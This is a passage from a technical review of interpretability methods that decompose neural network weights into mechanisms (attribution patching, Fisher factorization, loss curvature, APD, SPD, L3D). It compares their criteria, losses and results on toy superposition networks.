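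Chrisman and colleagues justify their assumption partly by the success of attribution patching. In activation patching, researchers replace a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another and measure the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates that change much faster by using a gradient.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with the measured effects for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. It was at least 42% on tasks that required recalling a fact. Most of the error came from nonlinearities later in the network. A second-order correction reduced the error in all 14 cases, though one case required splitting the correction into several steps. The size of the improvement varied widely. On the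 name task in GPT-2, the correction reduced the error from 18% to 3% when split into five steps. On factual recall in Gemma-2-9B, the error fell only from 61% to 57%. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) describes a milder problem. It reports that gradients overestimate the effect of a large intervention, but that multiplying them all by one fitted number removes most of the error. An error of that kind would not change the ranking of components.

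These studies changed activations, whereas L3D is about changing weights, so *Weight Patching* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It compares base Llama models with versions trained to follow instructions. The exact test copies the weights of one attention head or neuron from the trained version into the base model and measures the effect, and a gradient gives a quick estimate of that effect. The table shows how many of the top 20 heads and top 1,000 neurons in the exact test were also at the top of the gradient ranking, averaged over six tasks.

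| Model | Heads | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% |

These models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so even 49% is far above chance. Testing every neuron in the largest model took about 20 days, while computing the gradient took 28 seconds. Gradients are therefore good for making a shortlist, but they missed about half of the neurons that mattered most in the two larger models. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that local methods work well because large models have more weights than they need, which would make their landscapes smoother. The results for neurons do not support this, but the comparison is imperfect because the three models come from different generations and 1,000 neurons are a smaller share of a larger model.

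Rosser (2026), in the later paper *Gradient Atoms*, fine-tuned the language model Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 examples by training 2.2 million added parameters, then computed the gradient for each example. Rosser rescaled the gradients so that steep directions would not dominate, and split them into 500 sparse directions, called atoms. Moving the added parameters along one atom raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving them the other way lowered it to zero. This is good evidence that a local gradient can point towards a large change in behaviour.

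The 94% rate of bulleted answers is weaker evidence for a separate mechanism. About 40 of the 100 test questions were neutral ones that did not call for a list, so the model must have used bullets on most of those too. An atom's coherence is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of its top examples, and only 43 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.1. The bulleted-list atom scored 0.103. An atom for yes-or-no answers scored 0.647 but could raise the rate of such answers by only 12 percentage points.

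### Fisher matrices

L3D has an older relative that needs no reference output. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, use the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a network's predicted probabilities are to small changes in its weights. For one input x, it is the average of

∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ

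over the outputs y, weighted by their predicted probabilities. For a small weight change δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately ½δᵀF(x)δ. If the output of the two-weight network is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, F(x) is xxᵀ. For (1, 0), this matrix has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so only the first weight matters, just as in L3D.

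Matena and Raffel approximate each input's matrix as a sum of shared rank-one pieces:

F(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼhⱼhⱼᵀ

where hⱼ is a direction in parameter space and Aᵢⱼ, which cannot be negative, is the amount that input i uses. For a model with 360 million parameters, each F has about 10¹⁷ entries, so the researchers never write it out. They randomly compress the gradients to around 8,000 or 16,000 numbers and later reconstruct the full directions, assuming that most of their entries are close to zero.

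In the current version of the paper, human judges found a common theme in the top examples of 78% of the components for a topic-labelling task and 90% of those for trivia questions. They found one in at most 3% of random groups. One trivia component responded to questions about the year someone died. Moving the weights along a component's direction changed the predictions on its top examples 12 to 45 times as much as on random examples, depending on the task. Chrisman and colleagues have no comparable test on a real model.

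Matena and Raffel also compared their components with sparse autoencoder latents. They counted the components and latents whose top 16 examples all had the same correct label but did not all receive the same prediction from the model. This pattern suggests that a component or latent contributes useful evidence that other factors sometimes outweigh. On a task with 151 labels, 20.5% of the Fisher components and 6.3% of the latents met this criterion. However, they trained the autoencoder on one activation from each of only 23,700 examples, which is very little data for training one.

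### Curvature averaged over the data

Averaging the Fisher matrix over many inputs gives a measure of curvature, or how steeply the loss rises when the weights move in each direction. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, use this average to separate memorised text from more general abilities. For each MLP matrix W, they collect the activations a that enter it and the gradients g at its output, and approximate the curvature from the averages of aaᵀ and ggᵀ. If vⱼ and uᵢ are the eigenvectors of these two averages, with eigenvalues μⱼ and λᵢ, then

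W = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢᵀWvⱼ)uᵢvⱼᵀ

and the curvature along the rank-one piece uᵢvⱼᵀ is approximately λᵢμⱼ.

Earlier research had linked memorisation to high curvature, because a small weight change can ruin the prediction on a memorised example. But when curvature is averaged over many inputs, the directions used for memorisation have low curvature. Suppose that 1,000 inputs share one direction, with a curvature of 1 on each, and that each input also has a private direction, with a curvature of 100 on that input and 0 on the others. The shared direction has an average curvature of 1, but each private direction has an average of only 0.1. Removing the flattest directions should therefore remove memorised text first.

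Merullo and colleagues removed them from three layers of OLMo-2 7B. The share of memorised training passages that the model repeated exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The model kept 95–106% of its original scores on logical reasoning, but only 74–86% on recalling facts and 66–74% on arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned correctly up to the last step and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic scores may have fallen because arithmetic depends on directions that few other inputs use, or because the model had memorised some of the sums, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

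Plain SVD removed recitation almost as well, lowering exact repetition to 3.0% with a slightly smaller loss of general language ability. The model repeated 16.1% of famous quotations after the curvature edit and 17.5% after the SVD edit. The curvature method had a clearer advantage in a smaller language model and in an image classifier. It sorts directions from widely shared to specialised but does not group them into mechanisms, so it describes the network more coarsely than L3D does.

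### Measurements from sampled weights

Researchers who use singular learning theory study the weights without decomposing them. They sample many weight settings near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss, and estimate the local learning coefficient from the average increase in loss. Varying only one head or MLP gives a coefficient for that component, and using only some of the data gives one for that subset. As Braun and colleagues point out, the researcher has to choose the subset in advance, whereas parameter decomposition finds the relevant inputs itself. L3D also finds them itself.

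Ji and colleagues checked such estimates against a circuit that matches closing brackets to opening ones in Pythia-1B, a language model with 144 heads and MLPs. They had identified the circuit separately, by intervening on the model. Components with higher coefficients tended to have larger effects when ablated, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit.

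They also found that the usual sampling procedure, despite being called local, moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they restricted it enough to preserve the predictions, the samples no longer contained useful information about the loss. They therefore sampled within a fixed region, where a quadratic function based on the Fisher matrix described the loss very accurately for small changes to the weights.

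Susceptibilities use sampled weights to connect components with particular tokens. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define the susceptibility of component C to a token y in context x as

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

Here φ_C is the increase in overall loss when only the weights of C change, ℓ_xy is the loss on that token, and L is the overall loss. If the changes to a head that raise the overall loss also make the token less likely, the head probably helps predict that token. In a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, patterns in these numbers separated the heads that continue repeated sequences from those that handle common short phrases.

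*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M. It represented each token by one number per attention head and grouped similar tokens, which produced 510 interpretable clusters, such as sentence openings and exponents in mathematical expressions. Half of the clusters matched a sparse autoencoder feature from the larger Pythia-70M. This suggests that measurements based on weights and on activations find some of the same structure, but it is hard to say why the other half had no match because the two models differ. The clusters show which tokens depend on the heads in similar ways, but they do not provide a direction in parameter space that someone could remove.

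## Splitting weights into components that can be removed when unused

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), a method for finding vectors in parameter space that someone can remove when the network isn't using them. In June 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* introduced a successor, SPD, which uses less memory and needs less tuning. Both methods look for parameter components that meet three criteria:

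- Faithfulness: the components sum to the network's weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible to produce its output on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component involves few weight matrices and has a low rank in each of them.

### Why one criterion is not enough

Several components can share a weight, as long as their values add up to it. If a weight is 2, one component may contain 5 in that position and another −3. Braun and colleagues allow this because training does not necessarily give each mechanism its own weights. Infinitely many sets of components therefore satisfy faithfulness. A single component containing the whole network explains nothing, yet it satisfies faithfulness and uses only one component per input.

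The pentagon network's encoder shows how the criteria work together. Suppose each of the five features is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Then at least one is present on 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, of inputs. The table compares four ways to split the encoder into components that sum to it exactly.

| Components | Average number in use per input | Average total rank in use per input |
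|---|---|---|
| The whole encoder | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Two SVD pieces | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ten single weights | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Five columns | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each column is in use only when its own feature is present, so on average 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 columns are in use. With SVD pieces in a typical orientation, the network needs both whenever any feature is present, which gives an average of 2 × (1 − 0.95⁵) = 0.45. Aligning one piece with a column lowers this only to 0.41. The five columns, which are the ground truth for this network, score best when the measure counts rank as well as the number of components. Counting components alone would slightly favour leaving the encoder whole, because it ignores the whole encoder's rank of two.

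This result depends on sparse inputs. If each feature were present more than about 36% of the time, the split into two SVD pieces would need fewer active parts than the split into five columns.

APD minimises the number of components used on each input instead of the total number. When Filan asked why, Sharkey replied that the team also wants a small total, and expected to get one if the network reuses the same mechanisms on different inputs. Filan pointed out that no term in the loss directly rewards a small total. But the total would be a poor target by itself, because it would favour the two SVD pieces over the five columns.

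Faithfulness also rules out descriptions that, like a transcoder, match only the network's outputs.

### Counting bits

The criteria come from the minimum description length principle, according to which the best explanation is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. Braun and colleagues imagine writing down, for each input, which components the network uses and how strongly it uses each rank-one part of them. With C components in total, it takes log₂C bits to name one. If recording one strength takes α bits, the description of an input costs

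Σ (log₂C + α × rank of P_c)

where the sum covers the components P_c in use on that input, and the rank is the total over all of a component's matrices. The first term corresponds to minimality and the second to simplicity.

The formula determines when two rank-one parts belong together. If they always occur together, they cost 2 log₂C + 2α bits as separate components but only log₂C + 2α as one. If they sometimes occur apart, the merged component wastes α bits each time the network uses only one of them. For two equally common parts, merging saves bits if, whenever one is in use, the other is too with a probability of more than

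2α / (2α + log₂C)

With 1,024 components and 8 bits per strength, this threshold is 62%. Lowering α lowers the threshold, and when α is zero, all the components merge back into the original network. With a very large α, every component has rank one. The decomposition depends on the choice of α, so the principle does not single out one as correct.

Filan asked why the principle couldn't settle such choices automatically. Sharkey answered that researchers first have to fix other quantities, such as how much error to accept, and can then look for the shortest description. They may be able to map out the best trade-offs, but Sharkey doubted that any of these would be the single optimum.

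Whether components are merged also depends on the data. Filan gave the example of a car, whose steering wheel and speedometer are both in use whenever someone drives. Treating them as one component would save bits, although a mechanic would consider them separate. Sharkey agreed that a decomposition needs data in which such parts are not always used together, for example from a test bench where the wheels turn but nobody steers.

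### Attribution-based decomposition

APD starts with a set of random components, each a vector with as many entries as the network has weights. It leaves the biases whole and treats them as one component that is always in use, as SPD does later. If θ is the vector of the network's weights and f(x, θ) is its output, each training step works as follows:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs, and compute the gradient of each output with respect to the weights.
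2. Use these gradients to calculate an attribution for each component on each input, which estimates how much the component matters there.
3. Keep the components with the largest attributions, so that an average of k remain per input across the batch.
4. Add up the kept components to make a new set of weights, κ(x), and run the network again with these.
5. Adjust the components to reduce the total loss.

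The attribution of component P_c is

A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σₒ (∇fₒ(x) · P_c)² )

where d is the number of outputs and ∇fₒ is the gradient of output o. The dot product estimates how much that output would change if someone removed the component, assuming that the output changes in a straight line.

For example, the two-weight network from the discussion of L3D outputs 2x₁ + 3x₂, and its weights can be split into the components (2, 0) and (0, 3). On the input (1, 0), the gradient is (1, 0), so the attributions are 2 and 0. With k = 1, APD keeps the first component, and the second run gives the correct output, 2. If the components were (1, 1) and (1, 2) instead, both attributions would be 1. Dropping either component would halve the output, and the resulting error would push the components towards a better split.

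The total loss has one term for each criterion:

‖θ − Σ P_c‖² + β D(f(x, θ), f(x, κ(x))) + α Σ λᵖ

D measures how far the second run's output is from the original output, and α and β set the relative weight of the terms. In the last term, each λ is a singular value of one of the kept components' matrices, and p is at most 1. This term is used in place of the rank, the number of nonzero singular values, because the rank changes in jumps and gradient descent cannot reduce it directly. With p = 1, a matrix with two singular values of 1 has a penalty of 2. A rank-one matrix whose squared entries have the same sum has a single singular value of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41.

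Matching the final output may not be enough, because the kept components could produce it by a different computation from the full network's. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore also trained the second run to match some of the network's hidden activations. Matching all of them would be a mistake, because unused components can add small amounts of interference to hidden activations. A later nonlinearity removes this interference, so the kept components should not have to reproduce it. The researchers consider the choice of activations to match an open problem.

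### Three weaknesses of APD

Memory is the most obvious obstacle, because every component is as large as the network. A larger network probably also has more mechanisms, so in the worst case memory use grows with the square of the number of weights. For the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues later decomposed, 10,000 full-size components would contain 670 billion numbers. Braun and colleagues expected that later versions could avoid most of this memory use by limiting each component to a low rank or to a few layers.

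APD is also very sensitive to k. It tends to combine two features in one component if k is too low, and it spreads one feature over several if k is too high. Sharkey told Filan that the team had searched for values that produced the known mechanisms of each toy network, which is impossible for a network whose mechanisms nobody knows.

Even knowing the features did not determine k. The five-feature network averages 0.25 features per input, but Braun and colleagues used k = 0.211. A larger version with 40 features averages two per input, and they used k = 1. In a summary of the work, researchers at Apollo Research wrote that the results had needed a lot of tuning and that some components still mixed mechanisms, which they suspected top-k selection caused. A component that narrowly misses the cut also gets no training signal from the second run, even if it should have been included.

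The third weakness is that APD's attributions, like L3D's gradients, describe only small changes. Sharkey's example was an attention head that attends almost entirely to one position. Suppose there are two positions, and one component raises the score of the first by 10. The softmax function, which turns scores into shares of attention, gives the first position a share of 0.99995. The gradient is then so small that removing the component is estimated to lower the share by only 0.0005. Removing it actually makes the scores equal, so the share falls to 0.5. APD could therefore discard the component that determines where the head attends, and train others to replace it.

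The low-rank penalty causes a smaller problem by shrinking singular values. A component can end up pointing in the right direction but being too small, and other components then have to supply the rest, because faithfulness requires the components to add up to the full weights.

### Rank-one subcomponents

SPD replaces full-size components with much smaller pieces. It approximates each weight matrix as a sum of C rank-one subcomponents:

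W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

Each V_c is an input direction and each U_c an output direction. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a subcomponent takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. C can be larger than the matrix's rank, and the directions don't have to be at right angles, so SPD can represent the five columns of the pentagon's encoder.

Each subcomponent has rank one and belongs to a single matrix, so a mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several layers consists of several subcomponents. Researchers have to group these afterwards by looking for subcomponents that the network tends to use on the same inputs. Because subcomponents have rank one, SPD needs no simplicity term during training, which also removes the cause of the shrinkage.

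### Causal importance

SPD replaces attributions with causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. If g is 0, removing any amount of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged, and if g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay at full strength. A value of 0.95 means reducing it by up to 5% should make no noticeable difference.

Measuring this directly would take too many runs, so SPD trains a small function to predict it. Each subcomponent has its own tiny MLP, with 16 hidden neurons in most of the toy experiments. The MLP receives only one number,

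h_c = V_c · a

where a is the activation vector that enters the weight matrix. This number is the amount of the subcomponent's input direction that is present. The MLP's output then passes through a function that cuts it off at 0 and 1, apart from a slight slope outside that range that keeps the gradients from vanishing.

The predicted importance determines how much SPD may ablate the subcomponent. For each one, SPD draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and computes a mask

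m = g + (1 − g)r

The mask is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between g and 1. SPD multiplies each subcomponent by its mask and adds the results to get a masked matrix, W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ. It then runs the network with the masked matrices and compares the output with the original network's.

The training loss has four terms. In the table, N is the number of weights, L is the number of matrices, and S is how many sets of masks SPD draws at each step. One set was enough in the experiments.

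| Term | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | (1/N) Σ (W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ)², over all entries of all matrices | Makes the subcomponents sum to the weights |
| Random masking | (1/S) Σ D(f(x, W′), f(x, W)) | Keeps the output unchanged when SPD masks every matrix at once |
| Random masking, one matrix at a time | (1/LS) Σ D(f(x, W with one matrix masked), f(x, W)) | Makes the same test with less noise |
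| Importance | Σ gᵖ, over all subcomponents | Pushes predicted importances towards zero |

The total loss is the first term plus the other three, each multiplied by its own coefficient (β₁, β₂ and β₃). Without the importance term, SPD could predict g = 1 for every subcomponent, which would ablate nothing and give no reconstruction error.

The pentagon's encoder shows how the terms balance. Suppose that the subcomponents are the five columns and that only feature 1 is present, at strength 1. The other four columns read features that are absent, so their masks make no difference, and their importances can fall to zero without causing any error. Column 1 is different, because its mask scales the whole hidden vector. If the resulting error is (1 − m)², then its average over masks between g and 1 is (1 − g)²/3. With p = 1, adding the importance term gives

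(1 − g)²/3 + β₃g

which is smallest at g = 1 − 1.5β₃. For this network, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* used β₃ = 0.003, so in this simplified version g would settle at 0.9955. The importance terms for the five columns therefore add up to about 0.25β₃ on an average input. Two SVD pieces would cost about 0.45β₃, because both have to stay near full strength whenever any feature is present. Training thus favours the columns, for the same reason that they did best on rank and number of parts together.

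The exponent p can even be larger than 1. In a sparse autoencoder, this would encourage splitting, because two identical latents with activations of 0.5 would have half the squared penalty of one latent with an activation of 1. In SPD, splitting an important subcomponent in half doubles the penalty, because both halves are still needed and each has an importance near 1.

Causal importance differs slightly from the usual idea that something matters if removing it changes the result. Suppose the output changes only if two subcomponents are both missing. Neither would seem to matter if ablated alone. But random masks sometimes remove most of both, so SPD has to give at least one of them a high importance, though it may not matter which.

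### Why SPD ablates at random

It isn't enough to delete every subcomponent with low importance and check that the rest produce the right output, though that would be simpler. Some decompositions pass this test without describing the network's mechanisms. Braun and colleagues had described the general loophole in the APD paper. Someone could train separate expert networks, each of which does one of the original network's tasks in its own way, and add a final component equal to the original weights minus all the experts. The components would sum to the original weights, and a single expert would be enough for each input, but the experts need not work the way the original network does.

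A small version of this trick can be built in the pentagon network. Inserting a 2 × 2 identity matrix, I, between the encoder and the decoder leaves the hidden vector unchanged. An ordinary decomposition splits I into two rank-one subcomponents, and almost every input with a feature present needs both.

A fake decomposition can be built that seems to need only one subcomponent when a single feature is present. Let w₁ to w₅ be the encoder's columns, each of length 1. The subcomponent w₁w₁ᵀ maps w₁ to itself, so it gives the correct result by itself when only feature 1 is present. The same is true of the other four. These five subcomponents sum to 2.5 × I, because the columns are evenly spaced. Two filler subcomponents that add up to −1.5 × I bring the sum back to I, so the decomposition is perfectly faithful, and the fillers go unnoticed if they are never in use.

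The next table shows the fake identity matrix's output when the input is w₁ and w₁w₁ᵀ stays at full strength. The correct output is w₁.

| Mask on the other four subcomponents | Mask on the two fillers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | w₁ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | w₁ |
| 1 | 1 | w₁ |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5w₁ |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5w₁ |

Deleting or halving all the unused parts together still gives the correct output, because their contributions cancel. The fake decomposition gives the wrong output only when the masks differ. If SPD draws all six masks independently between 0 and 1, the average squared error is 0.31, compared with a squared length of 1 for the correct vector. At β₃ = 0.003, the fake decomposition's importance term is only 0.003 lower than the ordinary decomposition's, so the ordinary decomposition has a much lower loss.

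The fake also lets the importance function perform part of the network's computation, because the function has to choose the right one of five subcomponents for each input. Random masks prevent this because the function can only control which parts may vary and cannot reliably turn them off. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* notes that researchers should therefore be free to use a more powerful importance function. In a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, a very powerful encoder might compute features that the network itself does not represent.

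Braun and colleagues had already defined unused components as those that can be removed from the network, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing its output. Checking every combination is impossible, because 100 unused subcomponents can be kept or deleted in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, even before counting partial ablations. APD therefore relied on attributions to indicate whether components were unused. Those attributions might well have exposed this fake, since a filler of −1.5 × I would have a larger attribution than w₁w₁ᵀ and top-k selection would keep it. SPD instead samples combinations and measures their actual effect on the output.

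This gives SPD a better training signal as well. Nearly every subcomponent contributes a little to each masked run, even if its predicted importance is zero, so the error can correct a wrong prediction. APD, by contrast, trained only the components it had selected. However, random sampling may miss a rare combination that breaks the network, so Goodfire's later method, VPD, searches for harmful masks.

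### Choosing the settings without knowing the answer

SPD no longer requires choosing k, but it still requires choosing β₃, the coefficient of the importance term. Any positive value would work in an ideal case with no noise and no interference from unused mechanisms. In practice, too low a value leaves unnecessary subcomponents in use, and too high a value pushes even necessary ones well below full strength.

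*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* suggests several checks for networks whose mechanisms are unknown. The masked network should perform almost as well as the original, with no more error than interference could plausibly cause. On most inputs, at least some importances should reach 1. The decomposition should also recover any mechanisms researchers already understand, such as one mechanism per token in the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. Researchers can also insert a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, and check that SPD handles it correctly. These checks can reveal a bad setting, but passing them does not prove that the rest of the decomposition is right.

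The importance function may also be too limited, because its only input is how much of a subcomponent's input direction is present, while later layers may determine whether the subcomponent matters. If a later layer ignores the subcomponent's output on some inputs, the function may be unable to distinguish those inputs from the others and will have to keep the importance high on all of them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* proposes giving the function information from the rest of the network.

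Grouping subcomponents also remains a problem. In the toy networks, the researchers already knew which subcomponents belonged together, so they did not need an algorithm to find out. APD's penalty adds up the rank in every matrix, and SPD counts each matrix's subcomponents separately. Both methods can therefore penalize a computation more when it is spread over three layers than when it is in one, even if it functions as a single step in the network.

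Both methods also assume that mechanisms combine by addition in parameter space, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. This holds approximately in theoretical designs for running many small circuits in one network, and in the toy networks in the APD paper. But this is limited evidence about large language models, which could have mechanisms that can't be described as a sum of separately removable vectors.

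Rank-one subcomponents reduce memory use, but a full decomposition still takes a lot of compute because SPD has to train every subcomponent over the whole range of data. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore look only for the components that process chosen inputs, and use one high-rank component for everything else.

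## Toy tests with more features than dimensions

APD, SPD and L3D each have a loss that should be lowest when the parts are right, but training may not reach that minimum. Researchers therefore test the methods on small networks whose mechanisms they believe they know. The simplest of these networks pass their inputs through a narrow hidden layer and apply a nonlinearity only at the output.

### How a test works

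Researchers train a network on a task chosen because it implies certain mechanisms, then decompose the network into parts. They match each expected mechanism to the part that most resembles it and score how closely the two match.

For the pentagon network, the expected mechanisms are the five columns of W, each in its own matrix. Braun and colleagues gave three reasons for this choice: the five matrices sum to W, each has rank one, and when only one feature is present, its matrix can replace W with almost no change in the output. These reasons match the three criteria that APD optimises. Recovering the columns therefore shows that training can find the solution the criteria favour, but not that the criteria are right. The columns have some independent support, because when a feature is zero, its column can't affect the hidden vector.

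Two scores compare the parts with the expected columns. The mean max cosine similarity measures direction:

(1/m) Σⱼ max_c cos(P_cⱼ, Wⱼ)

Here m is the number of features, Wⱼ is column j of the encoder, and P_cⱼ is the same column of part c. A score of 1 means that for every expected column, some part has a matching column that points in exactly the same direction. The mean length ratio is the length of each best-matching column divided by the length of the expected one, averaged over all columns. If the expected column is (1, 0) and the best match is (0.9, 0.05), the cosine similarity is 0.998 and the length ratio is 0.90, so the match points in almost the right direction but is about a tenth too short.

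Neither score depends on the rest of the matched part, so an undecomposed copy of W would score a perfect 1 on both. A single rank-one part could not match all five columns of the pentagon, because its columns all lie along one line, but it could still contain pieces of columns that belong in other parts. Researchers therefore also plot the parts and check which inputs use them.

In two dimensions, a high cosine similarity can also easily arise by chance. If 20 parts pointed in random directions, the best match for each column would have an average similarity of about 0.98. With 50 random parts in ten dimensions, the average would be about 0.66, so larger networks give a more demanding test.

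L3D's main score is its reconstruction error, the length of the part of the gradient it fails to reconstruct relative to the length of the whole gradient. This error is computed without ground truth, so a low value does not prove that L3D found the expected subnetworks. A more direct check is to intervene on one subnetwork, such as by removing it or moving the weights along it, because the output should change only on inputs that use that subnetwork.

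### Five features in two dimensions, and forty in ten

In the usual version of this test, each feature is present on 5% of inputs, at a random strength between 0 and 1. Braun and colleagues found APD very brittle on the five-feature network, probably because the network's features interfere so much. They added a version with 40 features and ten hidden dimensions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* tests SPD on both networks.

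| Network | Method | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD found the right directions but made the columns 6–11% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that the low-rank penalty conflicts with the need to reproduce the network's interference, leading each component to learn small amounts of other features' columns. The shrinkage applies twice, because the network encodes with W and decodes with its transpose. A component that is 11% too short would by itself produce an output about 20% too low, before the bias is added.

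In the five-feature case, Braun and colleagues got even this result only by computing the attributions on the network rebuilt from APD's components instead of on the original network. This change did not help in other tests.

SPD recovered both the directions and the lengths. In the five-feature network, five of SPD's 20 subcomponents each learned one column, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. SPD gave the same result with different random seeds and needed less tuning than APD.

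Chrisman and colleagues decomposed the five-feature network into five rank-one subnetworks. Each subnetwork covered both the encoding and decoding of one feature, whereas SPD decomposes each matrix separately. The encoder directions were nearly parallel to the original columns, although some pointed the opposite way, which L3D treats as equivalent. The researchers attribute the 19% reconstruction error to interference when several features are present at once. They do not report a length ratio, which would mean little here because L3D fixes the length of every subnetwork at 1.

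They also moved the network's weights along each subnetwork and measured the effect on 1,000 inputs. The output for the matching feature changed most, and the outputs for features that overlapped with it changed slightly. Moving the weights far enough turned the feature's computation off. This supports the decomposition better than the reconstruction error does, because L3D's training used only gradients at the original weights.

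These tests are easier than they may sound. The features overlap in the hidden layer, but their mechanisms don't overlap in parameter space, because each entry of W belongs to exactly one column. Each feature also has its own input coordinate, so a person who suspected the right answer could read the mechanisms directly from the matrix.

The number of parts is also limited, since five is more than the encoder's rank of two but no more than its larger dimension. In the comments on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a reader suspected that SPD could never find more parts than a matrix's larger dimension. One of the researchers saw no reason why it couldn't, and had found many more in a matrix from a tiny language model, but called this result very preliminary. The researcher also conceded that none of the paper's toy networks showed it directly.

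One motive for decomposing weights is to separate a circuit's useful connections from interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that researchers have not tested this on a network whose interference is known. The tests above score only the columns of W, not whether a method can distinguish the useful reading of 1.00 for feature 1 from the unwanted 0.31 for its neighbours, both of which come from the product of W and its transpose.

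### Adding an identity matrix

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* made the test harder by inserting an identity matrix between the encoder and the decoder:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)

The extra matrix is there to test for feature splitting. A transcoder trained to imitate this step could keep adding narrower latents. SPD's subcomponents have to sum to the matrix, which should stop SPD from splitting it indefinitely. The researchers expected one subcomponent per feature in the encoder and one per hidden dimension in the identity matrix, for a total of 7 in the smaller network and 50 in the larger one.

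SPD found exactly those numbers. The encoder columns again had a cosine similarity of 1.000, with length ratios of 0.992 and 1.031. APD failed to learn the expected mechanisms.

The researchers did not use these scores for the identity matrix, because it has no particular pair of directions to find. Any two suitable rank-one matrices that sum to it are equally good, so only their sum can be right or wrong. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that the individual pieces of such a mechanism are meaningless, and that there is no reason to expect two training runs to return the same ones.

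The reader who questioned the number of parts also disputed the expected answer, arguing that if five features pass through the identity matrix, the important information is in five rank-one maps, one per feature. The researcher replied that splitting the matrix by feature is undesirable if the network applies the same linear map to every feature.

In the pentagon example, the reader's proposal would use five maps, the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ from the fake decomposition described earlier. These sum to 2.5 times the identity, so each must be scaled down to 0.4wᵢwᵢᵀ for the total to be correct. When only feature 1 is present, its own map supplies 40% of the hidden vector, and the other four maps have to supply the rest. Every input would need all five maps, whereas two ordinary pieces are enough. The expected answer therefore follows from the rule that parts must sum to the weights. The reader also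 doubted that rule, arguing that circuits which share weights should add up to more than the network contains. The researcher had not managed to devise a general scheme in which superposed circuits don't sum to the weights, which supports the rule but doesn't prove it.

The result also depends on the data. Vigouroux and Sharkey applied tPD, their targeted method, to the same network. With feature 2 as the only target, tPD found one subcomponent in each matrix, and the one from the identity matrix mapped feature 2's hidden direction to itself. With features 1, 2 and 3 as targets, tPD recovered the whole rank-two identity, because any two of the pentagon's directions span the plane.

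Training ordinary SPD on feature 2 alone worked less well. It found the correct encoder weights for that feature, but the subcomponents also had arbitrary weights for the other four features, since no training input contained them. tPD avoids this by training on ordinary inputs as well as the targets.

### Circuits that share weights

Chrisman and colleagues wanted a network whose mechanisms overlap in parameter space, as those of large networks probably do. They kept the architecture of the pentagon network but used ten inputs, five hidden units and ten outputs, and trained it to compute AX, where X is the input and A is a fixed matrix of random numbers between 0 and 3. Every input now contributes to every output, so the weights from the hidden layer to the first output are used for all ten inputs, and a weight is no longer part of only one circuit.

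Chrisman and colleagues expected one circuit per input, computing that input's contribution to all the outputs. L3D, with ten rank-one subnetworks, found a subnetwork for each input. The reconstruction error was 6.4%, much lower than the 19% for the pentagon. The researchers had predicted a lower error because more dimensions leave more room for directions that barely interfere. The lower error therefore doesn't show that L3D recovered these circuits more accurately than the pentagon's.

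A better check is whether the subnetworks contain the numbers in A. For each subnetwork, the researchers picked the hidden unit with the largest decoder weights and multiplied the encoder weight from the input to that unit by each weight from the unit to the outputs. Each product should be proportional to one number in A. Across the whole matrix, the products and the true numbers had an r² of 0.92, so a straight-line fit accounts for 92% of the variance.

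However, this score compares the subnetworks with the task, not with what the network learned. A linear map through five hidden units has rank at most five, while a random ten-by-ten matrix almost always has rank ten, so the network can only approximate AX. The ReLU at the output doesn't help, because the correct outputs are never negative. By a rough estimate, the best rank-five approximation captures about nine-tenths of the variance in such a matrix, so much of the missing 8% may be the network's error. Comparing the subnetworks with the product of the trained weight matrices would separate that error from L3D's.

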